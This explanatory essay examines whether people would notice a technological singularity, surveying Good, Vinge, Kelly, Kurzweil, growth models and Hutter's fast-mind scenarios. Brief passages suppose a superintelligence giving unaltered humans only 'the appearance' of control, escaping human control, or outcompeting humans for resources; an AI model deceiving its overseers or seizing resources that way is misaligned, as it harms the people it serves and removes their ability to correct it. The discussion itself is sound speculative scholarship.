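# Would People Notice a Technological Singularity, and Would Life Feel Different?

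## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to notice one?

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond what people can follow or foresee. In most accounts, artificial intelligence brings it about, but other possible routes include computer networks, direct links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Writers have argued for decades over whether it can happen and when. A separate dispute is over whether people living through it would realise what was going on, and whether love, boredom, quarrels and grief would feel to them much as they do now.

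### From Good to Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) set out the argument behind most versions of the singularity. He imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and its successors would do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

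The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

Good wrote very little about life alongside such machines. He thought people would fear and respect them, and perhaps even love them, all feelings people already have. But the quotation archive organism.earth also quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way".

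The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but he thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

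Vinge expected the change to be fast, by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating them in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He wrote that, from the human point of view, this would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules", perhaps "in the blink of ...".

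The words "from the human point of view" make the sentence about how the change would look to people. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, leaves them out and refers to "all the human rules" instead. Without the phrase, the sentence could be a claim about the world, true whether or not anybody was watching.

Vinge expected people to see signs before a singularity arrived. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster, and so would the idea of a singularity itself. Vinge guessed that ideas that had once taken decades to spread through the culture now took about eighteen months, though he conceded that his imagination might just be failing with age. The event that set off the singularity might still surprise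 even the researchers who caused it. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of late 2026 that period has not ended.

Vinge thought even the approach to a singularity could go unnoticed on one route, "intelligence amplification", which means making people more capable through better tools, networks and interfaces. He observed that people who develop these mostly do not recognise their work as a step towards greater intelligence.

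### Three claims in one word

The word has since acquired many meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, a horizon past which prediction fails, and the point when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Almost no one defends another of the nine, progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, and Vinge rejected it too. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the hypothesis, describes a singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in history beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. A historian could later confirm that such a discontinuity had happened, but it is much less clear that someone living in the week after it could.

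The most useful division for the question of noticing comes from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a set of comments that the economist Robin Hanson gathered in 1998. In one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three distinct things: very fast technological change, which he called "verticality"; superintelligence, the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones; and unpredictability, meaning that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. Any of these might happen without another, and then whether a singularity had taken place would depend on the definition.

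In a 1997 mailing-list message headed "Re: Black Goo", Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for the immensely accelerated change, whether or not anyone could predict the result, and calling the unpredictability "the horizon". Bostrom worried that people would otherwise use the word "singularity" as an excuse to stop thinking. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later made a similar three-way split and added that the claims support one another in their mild forms but tend to conflict in their strong ones. For example, if change follows a curve smooth enough for anyone to extend, the result is unlikely to be something nobody can foresee.

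People would also notice each of the three claims in a quite different way, so an argument that they would miss one may be no evidence that they would miss the others.

People notice the speed of change by comparing the present with an earlier state of the world that they remember or have recorded in figures. How easy this is depends on the timescale, and Sandberg's survey allows for singularities that run at the pace of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. A singularity at the pace of computers could be over before anyone made the comparison, while one at the pace of history might bring too little change within any single lifetime to stand out. The change may also not be very fast. Vinge regarded verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, doubted that everything would change within days or weeks of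 its arrival. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be safer.

Superintelligence is a property of a particular system, so people would learn of it by encountering or testing that system, or by hearing from someone who had. It could exist in one building without the rest of the world knowing. Sandberg gives a small model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, of why it might also surprise people. Suppose that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, equalling *a* + *bt* at time *t*. Suppose too that people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence well below their own, but much better at telling apart levels near it. The machine intelligence they perceive might then grow exponentially, as e^(*a* + *bt*). With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the perceived level rises from 1 to about 2.7 in the first year and from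 about 8,100 to about 22,000 in the tenth, although the machine's actual intelligence increases by the same amount in both years.

Sandberg offers the exponential only as an example of how perception might work, not based on measurements. If something like it is right, people would overlook the machines for a long time and then find them impossible to overlook. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge raises the stranger possibility that people might not recognise a superintelligence as an intelligence at all, and might take it for another force of nature.

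Unpredictability is a limit on what forecasters can know. People discover it when their forecasts fail or when they try to make one and cannot. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met it first, as "an opaque wall across the future" that stopped them writing plausible stories about the decades ahead. People could therefore notice it well before the event, though someone who never tries to forecast anything might not notice it at all. People living beyond the wall would not necessarily be bewildered by their surroundings, because they would know their daily lives from experience, even if someone in 1993 may have had no way to predict them.

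Several of the 1998 commentators thought the wall was less opaque than Vinge said, and Bostrom argued that people could understand a fair amount about superhuman minds. Vinge still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he put forward a milder version for discussion, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

### Recognition, pace and experience

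"Would people notice?" combines at least three questions. The first is whether people would know at the time that they were living through a singularity. The second is whether events would seem to them to be moving unusually fast. The third is whether daily experience would be different in kind, so that pleasure, pain, affection or boredom had some quality they lack today.

The answers can differ, because a person may recognise the change without feeling its pace or becoming any happier or sadder. Imagine a nurse who reads that machines now do nearly all medical research, and who sees her own ward curing illnesses that killed her patients a few years earlier. Asked whether the world has changed out of recognition, she says of course it has. But the changes reached her as one new protocol after another, and no particular month felt hurried. She still gets bored on night shifts and argues with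 her sister about their father. On a scale from nought to ten, she gives her life a seven, as she did ten years before.

Her brother could be the reverse case. He has no interest in the news and thinks talk of a singularity is hype. But he spends most evenings talking to a machine that understands him better than any friend has, and he now finds other people dull. His experience may have changed more than hers, but he attributes the change to getting older.

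Recognition differs from the other two because it requires a singularity to be under way. A person who wrongly believes that one is happening has not noticed anything. By contrast, people can feel that life is speeding up in a decade when little changes, or not feel it in one when a great deal does. It therefore helps to separate objective measures from subjective ones. An objective measure, such as economic output, computing power or life expectancy, gauges change without depending on how the change feels. A subjective measure rests on what people perceive, feel or report, such as how satisfied they are with life or whether the past ten years went by quickly. To establish that people recognised a singularity, a researcher would need objective measures to show that it took place and subjective measures to show that people believed it, because inferring one from the other can be badly misleading.

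### Who is doing the noticing

The answers also depend on who the observer is. Most discussion assumes an unenhanced human who lives among the new machines or at some distance from them. This observer is the easiest to imagine, and may also be the easiest to mislead. Vinge's description of the best outcome a person could ask for included kind treatment for those who stayed unaltered, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People in that position could live comfortably while wrongly believing they were in control.

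An enhanced human or a digital mind would be taking part in the change, and might think faster than a biological brain, better, or both. It would be well placed to know that something had happened. It would have more trouble judging how much its experience had changed, because the memory and judgment it used for the comparison would have changed too. Vinge raised a version of this problem in writing about immortality. He argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live forever without coming to resemble a tape loop, so it has to grow. He then asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough and looked back, with the mind it started as. A digital mind that had never been human would have no earlier life to compare with.

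A later historian has the figures, knows the outcome, and can pick a date for the turning point that nobody at the time would have picked. Vinge admitted that it would be more comfortable to regard these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. But the historian did not live through them, and can learn how fast things seemed to change and how daily life felt only from what people wrote down or told someone. People who found nothing remarkable in their days may not have written much.

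### Continuity and rupture

There are two broad positions on whether life would feel different. The continuity view is that human life would feel much the same through a singularity. People would still fall in love, compete with their neighbours and mourn their dead, with new machines in the background and new things to compete over. Someone who holds this view can accept that a singularity would cause upheaval by every objective measure, and that everybody would know about it.

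The rupture view is that a singularity would change how life feels beyond recognition, or would end human life. Vinge leaned this way. He worried that a singularity would not only remove humankind from centre stage but also contradict people's most deeply held notions of what it is to be someone. He listed physical extinction as one possibility, but was not sure it was the most frightening.

Neither view settles whether people would notice. Experience could stay the same during a change that everyone could see, or it could change greatly but so slowly that each generation thought its own way of feeling was normal. Extinction fits the scheme worst, because it would be the largest change in human history by any objective measure, yet if it came quickly enough, people might never notice it, and nobody would survive to report it. The two views can also both be right about different observers,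 if unaltered people lived much as before while those who chose enhancement became something their old friends could no longer understand.

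## Could people inside the transition see it happening?

The best-known argument that people would not recognise a singularity at the time comes from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay from his online book *The Technium*, Kelly accepted that a profound change was coming but thought it would be "completely imperceptible" to the people going through it. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new developed, until people slowly realised that it had been there for some time.

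### Kelly's argument

Kelly starts from the shape of exponential curves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before, had charted many technologies that grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On an ordinary chart, such a curve looks almost flat for a long while and then shoots up at the right-hand edge. If a quantity doubles every two years, it stands at one thirty-second of its final height ten years before the chart ends. That is true whether the chart ends in 1900, 2006 or 2100, so the steep part always falls just before the last date. If the chart is extended by a few decades, the stretch that looked vertical looks flat. Kelly concluded that the singularity on such charts is a phantom, and that Benjamin Franklin would have found one too if he had drawn such a chart in 1800.

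This shows only that an exponential chart does not single out a date. Kelly considered another part of his argument more important. When simple things combine into something more complex, as neurons combine into a mind, a new level of organisation appears, and Kelly argued that only something at that level can perceive it. People in the middle of a transition are still at the old level, so they cannot see the new one until they reach it and look back. They might notice things speeding up, but Kelly thought this would only hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game".

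The claim about levels does not depend on the claim about curves. When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader pointed out that phase transitions, like water turning to ice, are about how the parts are organised and not about the rate of change, so one could be coming even if no point on a curve marks a special rate. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now". A smooth curve is therefore no reason to think that people would miss the transition.

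### A neuron, a campfire and a dream

Kelly supports the claim about levels with three comparisons. In one, he says that from a neuron's viewpoint, the growth of a mind would be a slow, smooth gathering of more neurons, with no sense of disruption. But a neuron has no viewpoint, so it can't notice the neuron next to it any more than it can notice the mind. The example therefore shows nothing special about new levels. People, unlike neurons, can know a lot about the larger wholes they belong to. For example, a shopkeeper who can't see inflation in the price of one loaf can look up the price index.

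An interviewer made a similar comparison in 3:AM's *time will tell*, suggesting to Vinge that perhaps the singularity happened last Tuesday and people did not notice, just as the world's billions of ants have not noticed humans. The ant is a better comparison than the neuron because it perceives things. If a builder digs up its nest, the ant will respond to the damage without knowing what a builder is. People might likewise see everything a superintelligence did and never work out what was doing it. But they would still have noticed the change, even if they couldn't explain it, and Kelly makes a stronger claim than that.

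Kelly's second comparison is a friend's joke about cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them announces excitedly that they are all talking, using words. The others have no idea what he means and suspect he has been drinking. Kelly uses the story to show that people acquired language continuously and without perceiving it. But the caveman who speaks up does perceive it as it happens, and his difficulty is convincing the others.

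Nobody knows what the first speakers thought, since they left no records. They may well have missed the change. Language may have developed over so many generations that nobody lived through much of it, and early speakers would have had no words for discussing speech. These explanations are simpler than an inability to see a new level. By contrast, people had a word for the singularity decades before any such event. Writing, which Kelly also mentions, supports his argument less well. Children seldom remember learning to talk, but many remember learning to read, because by then they can already talk about what they are doing.

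The third comparison came from the technology analyst Esther Dyson, who told Kelly that people go through something like a singularity every morning when they wake up. In a dream, she said, you are unaware that you could become awake. This is usually true, though some sleepers realise that they are dreaming. But sleep dulls the judgment people would need to notice their condition. The comparison would support Kelly if a singularity also dulled people's judgment, perhaps because machines did most of their thinking, but he does not argue that it would. Dyson's example also fits a change that people cannot foresee but recognise within seconds, whereas Kelly expects them to recognise a singularity slowly.

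A more modest version of his argument still holds. People could follow the growth and feel its effects but be wrong about which of many changes was the important one.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he thought smooth growth could still be explosive once it reached a level that mattered to people. His example was the internet. When its predecessor, the ARPANET, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. This growth followed the same curve but changed the world far more.

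The difference comes from the number of people, which did not double every year along with the network. In a world of six billion people, 80,000 nodes is one for every 75,000 people, and 80 million is one for every 75. Kelly's point about the curve holds as long as the viewer can rescale the axes. But people cannot rescale the length of their lives, the hours in a day or the amount one person can read. The date when a growing quantity passes one of these limits is special to them, even if it doesn't stand out on the chart.

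Kurzweil's reply does not give people a way to know in advance which level will matter, and it shows only that they would notice the transition's consequences. Someone who saw email arrive at work in the 1990s noticed the internet, but may not have thought of it as part of an approaching singularity. The reply still refutes "completely imperceptible", if that phrase covers the transition's effects as well as its nature.

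### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Kelly's claim that no date stands out also depends on the growth being exponential. An exponential quantity follows

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d),

where x₀ is the starting amount and *d* is the doubling time. The doubling time never changes. People who measure it in 1950 and again in 2000 get the same answer, so it cannot show them how far along the curve they are. Even comparing it with a human lifespan does not help much. If *d* is 20 years, an 80-year life takes in four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase, and the same was true for everyone's grandparents.

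Hyperbolic growth is different. Here

x = C/(T − t),

where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula would give infinity. For *x* to double, the time left, *T* − *t*, has to halve, so each doubling takes half the time left. With 40 years to go, the doublings take 20 years, then 10, then 5. People living through this could measure the shortening and use it to estimate *T*, because the time remaining always equals the length of the doubling that has just finished.

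With 160 years left before the singularity, the quantity takes 80 years to double, about as long as a human life. With eight years left, it doubles in four, the time a student takes to finish a four-year degree.

The table compares a hyperbolic quantity that becomes infinite after 40 years with an exponential one. Both start at 1 and initially grow at 2.5% a year.

| Years elapsed | Hyperbolic level | Years to next doubling | Exponential level | Years to next doubling |
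|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 15 | 1.28 | 27.7 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 10 | 1.65 | 27.7 |
| 30 | 4.00 | 5 | 2.12 | 27.7 |
| 35 | 8.00 | 2.5 | 2.40 | 27.7 |
| 39 | 40.00 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 27.7 |

After ten years the levels differ by about 4%, which errors in the data could easily hide. After twenty years the hyperbolic quantity is 21% ahead, so someone with reasonably accurate data could tell which curve they were on with half the time still left.

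Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) tried this with the human population. Their paper, *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Crowding slows growth in many species, but the researchers suspected that a larger human population might grow faster, because people communicate and can cooperate. The estimates fitted a curve very close to a hyperbola, with a typical error of about 7%, and the curve ran to infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had known the formula and had the population figures available at the time.

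The date has now passed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, noted that the formula implied the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. But population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula remained fairly accurate until about 1993. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. When it came, there were just over eight billion people, and many countries were worried about having too few babies.

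The acceleration was real. The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and still found hyperbolic growth from about 1700, this time pointing to 2030. People living through the acceleration could therefore have detected it for centuries, but it did not guarantee that the growth would continue. The researchers who did detect it published at about the time it stopped.

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's 1998 commentators, thought this was typical. People had got excited about population, then energy use, then space travel, then computing, and he suspected that they always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

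Even if the acceleration continues, shrinking doubling times do not prove that growth will become infinite on some date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes growth that is faster than any exponential but always finite. For example, an AI system whose score is squared every year would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The score would double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks in the fourth year, but the score would still be finite at the end of every year.

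Ord argues that the key quantity is the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. If the loop can never take less than some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord thinks the loop is highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short. People hoping to see where an intelligence explosion was heading would therefore need to track the time between generations as well as the gains, and agree on what to measure. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

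*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a tongue-in-cheek blog post, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. A straight line fitted four of them better. Only the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI curved towards a date, in 2034. Pedersen joked that the machines were improving steadily while humans were accelerating. The four straight lines are weak evidence about the machines, because one measure was a test score that cannot rise above 100%, one had only two data points, and one was a price measure that Pedersen had already put on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth looks straight. But the post illustrates that people's attention to a change can follow a different curve from the change itself.

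### "It happened and you never noticed it!"

Vinge thought people would notice the singularity without having to fit any curves. The journalist Annalee Newitz filmed an interview with him at Comic-Con in 2011. The headline of the written interview, *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, ends with his answer that it will be "very obvious". The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011) quotes the signs he gave on film. Things would begin to happen in the real world "that no human has any explanation for", and you would meet people who said the singularity had happened and who could "demonstrably outperform you in everything you do".

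Vinge then joked that if 2070 came without a singularity, there would still be believers saying, "It happened and you never noticed it!" He thought the real event would be so spectacular that nobody could doubt it had happened.

Some of Vinge's signs would be easier to check than others. Anyone could set problems for a person who claimed to outperform them at everything. Unexplained events would be harder to judge, because most people already cannot explain much of what happens around them and assume that an expert could. They would have to hear from experts that no human had an explanation, and the experts would first have to be sure that they were not just stuck on an ordinary puzzle. But some of the events Vinge had in mind would leave little room for doubt. He also told Newitz that mountains might appear where there had been ocean, and that people would be able to solve differential equations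 in their heads. In the written interview, he expected physical reality to become as volatile as financial markets.

Newitz later doubted that it would be so obvious. *This Is What It Feels Like to Pass Through A Singularity*, which Newitz wrote for Gizmodo in 2013, suggests that people might notice a singularity only in retrospect, because they would have imagined the new world for so long that it would not surprise them. Mountains could rise from the ocean, and people would feel that they had always expected them. Newitz's example was Edward Snowden's revelation that year of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Many people responded that they had already known, or that only a fool would think his emails were private.

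This is a more plausible way to miss a great change than the one Kelly describes, because people only have to get used to ideas. But someone who shrugs at surveillance because he already assumed it was happening has noticed it, or at least believed in it, even if it didn't surprise him. Newitz also defines a singularity much more broadly, as any moment after which events would be almost incomprehensible to people who lived before it. City life in 2013 would count for someone from 1213. There have probably been many singularities in this sense, and none of them required superhuman intelligence.

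The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson went further and defended something like the position in Vinge's joke. In *The Singularity*, an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, he wrote that it had already happened and "We missed it." His mother was born into a world of firelight, horses and steam, and died in one where electronic communications and fast travel were everywhere. He expected people of his own generation to die in the world they were born into, because he thought the curve of technological change was already flattening out. Unlike the believers of 2070, he gave reasons that someone could check. But his mother's generation almost certainly noticed the change from horses to aeroplanes, even if they did not think of it as a singularity.

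### Who would be in a position to notice?

Some of the 1998 commentators thought the answer would vary from person to person. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity not to take part. If a small group went "beyond view", he wrote, the rest would "barely be aware". He also doubted that the group would get as far as the equations suggest, because nothing works perfectly in real life and a "resistive term" can stop any singularity. The hyperbola above comes from the equation dx/dt = x²/C. With a drag term added, the equation becomes dx/dt = x²/C − bx³. Growth then levels off as *x* approaches 1/(bC), and the vertical line disappears.

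Benford's picture is not entirely consistent. He also warned that those who went ahead would have to protect themselves from "outraged humanity", since envy is eternal. But people could not be outraged by a group they were barely aware of. Perhaps they would resent the group's great advantage without understanding what its members had become.

Chislenko thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no working model of where technology and society were heading. A future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present did. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands, has many possible points of entry, and keeps moving as people approach it. On this view, there is no single date for everyone to notice. A specialist might lose track of events years after her neighbour did, and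 the neighbour would notice little change on the day the specialist lost track.

In a comment first posted to a futurist mailing list, Damien Sullivan considered bewilderment largely a matter of perspective. Progress looks bewildering to someone who imagines standing still while it goes past, as it might have to hunter-gatherers who suddenly met an industrial society. But Sullivan found it implausible that the people causing a singularity, or eagerly following it, would be unable to keep up. He thought everyone else could probably keep up too, though they might need a far better education than schools then offered. He allowed that beings who thought a thousand times faster might arise and overwhelm everyone.

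Sullivan's point also applies to speed, since people who keep up may understand what is happening and find its pace normal. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, reported a similar hope among enthusiasts for intelligence amplification, that the singularity might be "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions" if people kept getting smarter. Vinge himself thought this would be safe only if it happened gradually. It would also leave out anyone who could not get the enhancements or did not want them.

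### The black-hole comparison

Kelly and Kurzweil both traced the word "singularity" to black holes. A black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary that nothing inside can escape, not even light. Kurzweil said he was comparing the singularity to this horizon, not to a point of infinity. People outside cannot see past the horizon, but they can use their intelligence to infer what lies beyond it, and he thought the same was true of life after a singularity.

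According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. The danger to her body comes from the difference between the pull of gravity on her feet and on her head. At the horizon, this difference shrinks with the square of the hole's mass, so it is a hundred times smaller for a hole ten times as massive. At the horizon of a black hole with the mass of ten suns, the pull would vary by about ten million times the Earth's gravity over a metre, and the difference would tear her apart before she got there. The hole at the centre of the Milky Way has the mass of about four million suns, and the pull at its horizon would vary by less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity over the same distance.

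No instrument inside her cabin could detect the horizon either. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which light can never escape, so its exact position depends on everything that falls into the hole in the future. This resembles Kelly's idea of a transition that people can locate only by looking back.

But the astronaut could still calculate roughly when she crossed the horizon, even though she felt nothing, if she knew the black hole's mass and her distance from it. People approaching a singularity might do the same by measuring doubling times or testing what machines can do.

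Nothing nearby marks a black hole's horizon because the laws of physics are the same on both sides. A society's rules may not stay the same through a technological singularity. In the slides for a 2005 talk, Vinge compared the singularity to a place in physics "where the rules profoundly change". If the rules of daily life changed, people could find out by trying to do something ordinary, such as getting a job. The comparison also assumes an observer who stays outside, but a technological singularity lies ahead in time, and everyone who lives long enough will reach it.

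After crossing the horizon, the astronaut keeps falling towards the centre, which physicists call the singularity. She would notice the stretching, which grows without limit as she nears the centre and kills her.

### Soft and hard takeoffs

Whether people could see the transition happening depends largely on how long it takes. In his slides, Vinge distinguishes a "soft takeoff", which lasts years, from a "hard takeoff", which might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He describes the start of a hard takeoff as more like an earthquake or an avalanche than a social change.

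A soft takeoff gives people time to notice. Statisticians could publish figures, researchers could test each new machine, and Kurzweil's thresholds would arrive one after another. But it also gives people time to adjust, and Kelly and Newitz are most persuasive on this point. Vinge accepted that the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be debatable. People could agree on every fact about the past ten years and still disagree about whether a singularity had just ended, was under way or had yet to begin. The Industrial Revolution also lasted for decades, so whether people recognised it at the time is a natural historical test.

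A hard takeoff would leave no time for argument or for most kinds of measurement. If a hyperbolic process had 100 hours to go, its next three doublings would take 50, 25 and 12.5 hours. A computer that logged the process every minute could easily detect the pattern. An office that published economic figures every three months would have figures from before the event and, if it was still operating, from after it, but none from during it.

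Vinge thought such speed was possible. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he imagined a laboratory experiment that finally works and transforms the world within hours. He pointed to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and again to the rise of humans among the animals.

If the takeoff reached the physical world in those hours, as Vinge expected, nobody could mistake the result for ordinary life, but most people would find out only after it had happened. If it went badly, they might not survive much longer. If the takeoff stayed inside computers at first, most people would go to work as usual that week. Only the people watching the machine could see it begin, and they might not be watching closely, since Vinge thought a hard takeoff could start as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment".

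## What would fast digital minds and ordinary humans each experience?

A mind running on a computer would have the same thoughts in less time on faster hardware. Subjective time is time as counted by a mind's own thoughts, so a mind that runs twice as fast as a person lives two subjective years in one calendar year. If such minds drove a singularity, they and the people watching them could disagree about whether anything was speeding up, because each group would judge the pace by its own subjective time.

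In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls a software mind taking part in the singularity an "insider" and an ordinary, unaccelerated human watching it an "outsider".

### Two clocks

The argument for a finish date goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff expected that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years instead, and that the halving time would keep shrinking as money bought more of them. He wrote this as two equations:

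dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, *R* is yearly spending, and *A* is set so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if a year's budget could buy computing power equivalent to a tenth of the human community at the starting price, and only about twice as long with a tenth of that budget. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

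Solomonoff's researchers become more numerous, but none of them has to think faster, so his model needs only one clock. Yudkowsky added the second in a 1996 essay that Hutter quotes. Computing speed doubles every two years. Researchers do the work, so it really doubles every two years of work. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, it doubles every two subjective years of work. Suppose they start at human speed. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The calendar times add up to

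2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

In this version the AIs get new hardware only at the end of each two-year stretch. If they benefit from every improvement at once, their speed after *s* subjective years is 2^(s/2) times human speed, and each short stretch of subjective time takes 2^(−s/2) times as long by the calendar. Adding up all the stretches gives

∫₀^∞ 2^(−s/2) ds = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

An endless subjective future fits into less than three calendar years.

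| Subjective years lived | Speed relative to a human | Calendar time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 32 | 33 days |
| 20 | about 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 40 | about 1 million | 87 seconds |
| 80 | about 1 trillion | 0.00008 seconds |

An insider sees computers double in speed every two years of her own time, at age 80 just as at 20, so her curve is exponential. An outsider who plots the speed of the same computers against calendar time gets a hyperbola. Kelly's claim that no date stands out would therefore be right only on the insider's clock.

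The argument depends on whether progress in computing tracks calendar time or the amount of thinking researchers do. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that the historical record fits both, because every researcher so far has thought at human speed. He preferred the second because thinking, rather than the passage of time, produces chip designs.

He also worked out that if chip designers running at 1,000 times human speed got stuck for ten subjective years, outsiders would see a pause of less than four days, which hardly any of them would notice.

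Yudkowsky said none of this was "the tiniest bit realistic". He mainly objected that it dealt only with faster minds, when he thought smarter ones mattered more. A chimpanzee cannot do in 100 years what a human does in 95, although the two species share about 95% of their genes.

### Hutter's cases

Hutter considered the difference between speed and intelligence by imagining a virtual world of software minds, perhaps uploaded from human brains. What these minds would notice if they got more computing power depends on what they used it for.

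Suppose the whole virtual world speeds up, minds and surroundings together. A virtual kettle would still boil in the time it takes to read a few pages of a virtual newspaper. Hutter concluded that the inhabitants could not recognise the change from within. If they could see the physical world, it would appear to slow down, and if the speed-up followed a hyperbola, it would appear almost to stop. The humans outside would seem slower to them, but not less intelligent.

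Fast digital minds would have endless time on their own clocks, while ordinary humans would see everything happen by a certain date. The opposite happens at a black hole, where a falling astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time on her own watch, but a distant observer never quite sees her cross the horizon.

If a digital mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it notices at once because everything around it seems slow. It gets less new information for each hour of thought but has more time to consider it, like a chess player given a week for every move. Hutter expected this extra time to improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a few facts.

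Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing the mind down. Hutter's example is a worker held up by slow colleagues, who gets more done if they answer faster. More information arrives between decisions, so they are better informed but less carefully thought out, and past some point the mind cannot take in any more. An ordinary person living among fast machines would be in much the same position.

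The extra computing power could also be used to run more minds at the same speed. Hutter argued that no individual would then become vastly more intelligent. The society as a whole might, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he was not sure that a society keeps getting more intelligent as it grows. Its members would not experience an intelligence explosion even if there was one. They might still find the times hectic, because a larger society can produce more inventions in a year, and a year would feel as long to them as before.

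What outsiders see depends on where the computers get their matter. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is rearranged into better and better computers until no better arrangement is possible. Outsiders could record what happened inside and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall behind. If the insiders ran at 1,000 times human speed, each day would add more than two and a half years of events to the backlog. Eventually the outsiders' instruments would also be too slow, and would capture only rough statistics, such as the heat given off. Any data they could still record might look like noise, because perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. The insiders might agree to talk slowly to outsiders for a while, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information.

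In an outward explosion, the computers stay as they are but take up more and more matter. Outsiders then have to compete with them for resources, and Hutter expected the outsiders to lose. They could flee, but the expansion would eventually catch up with them.

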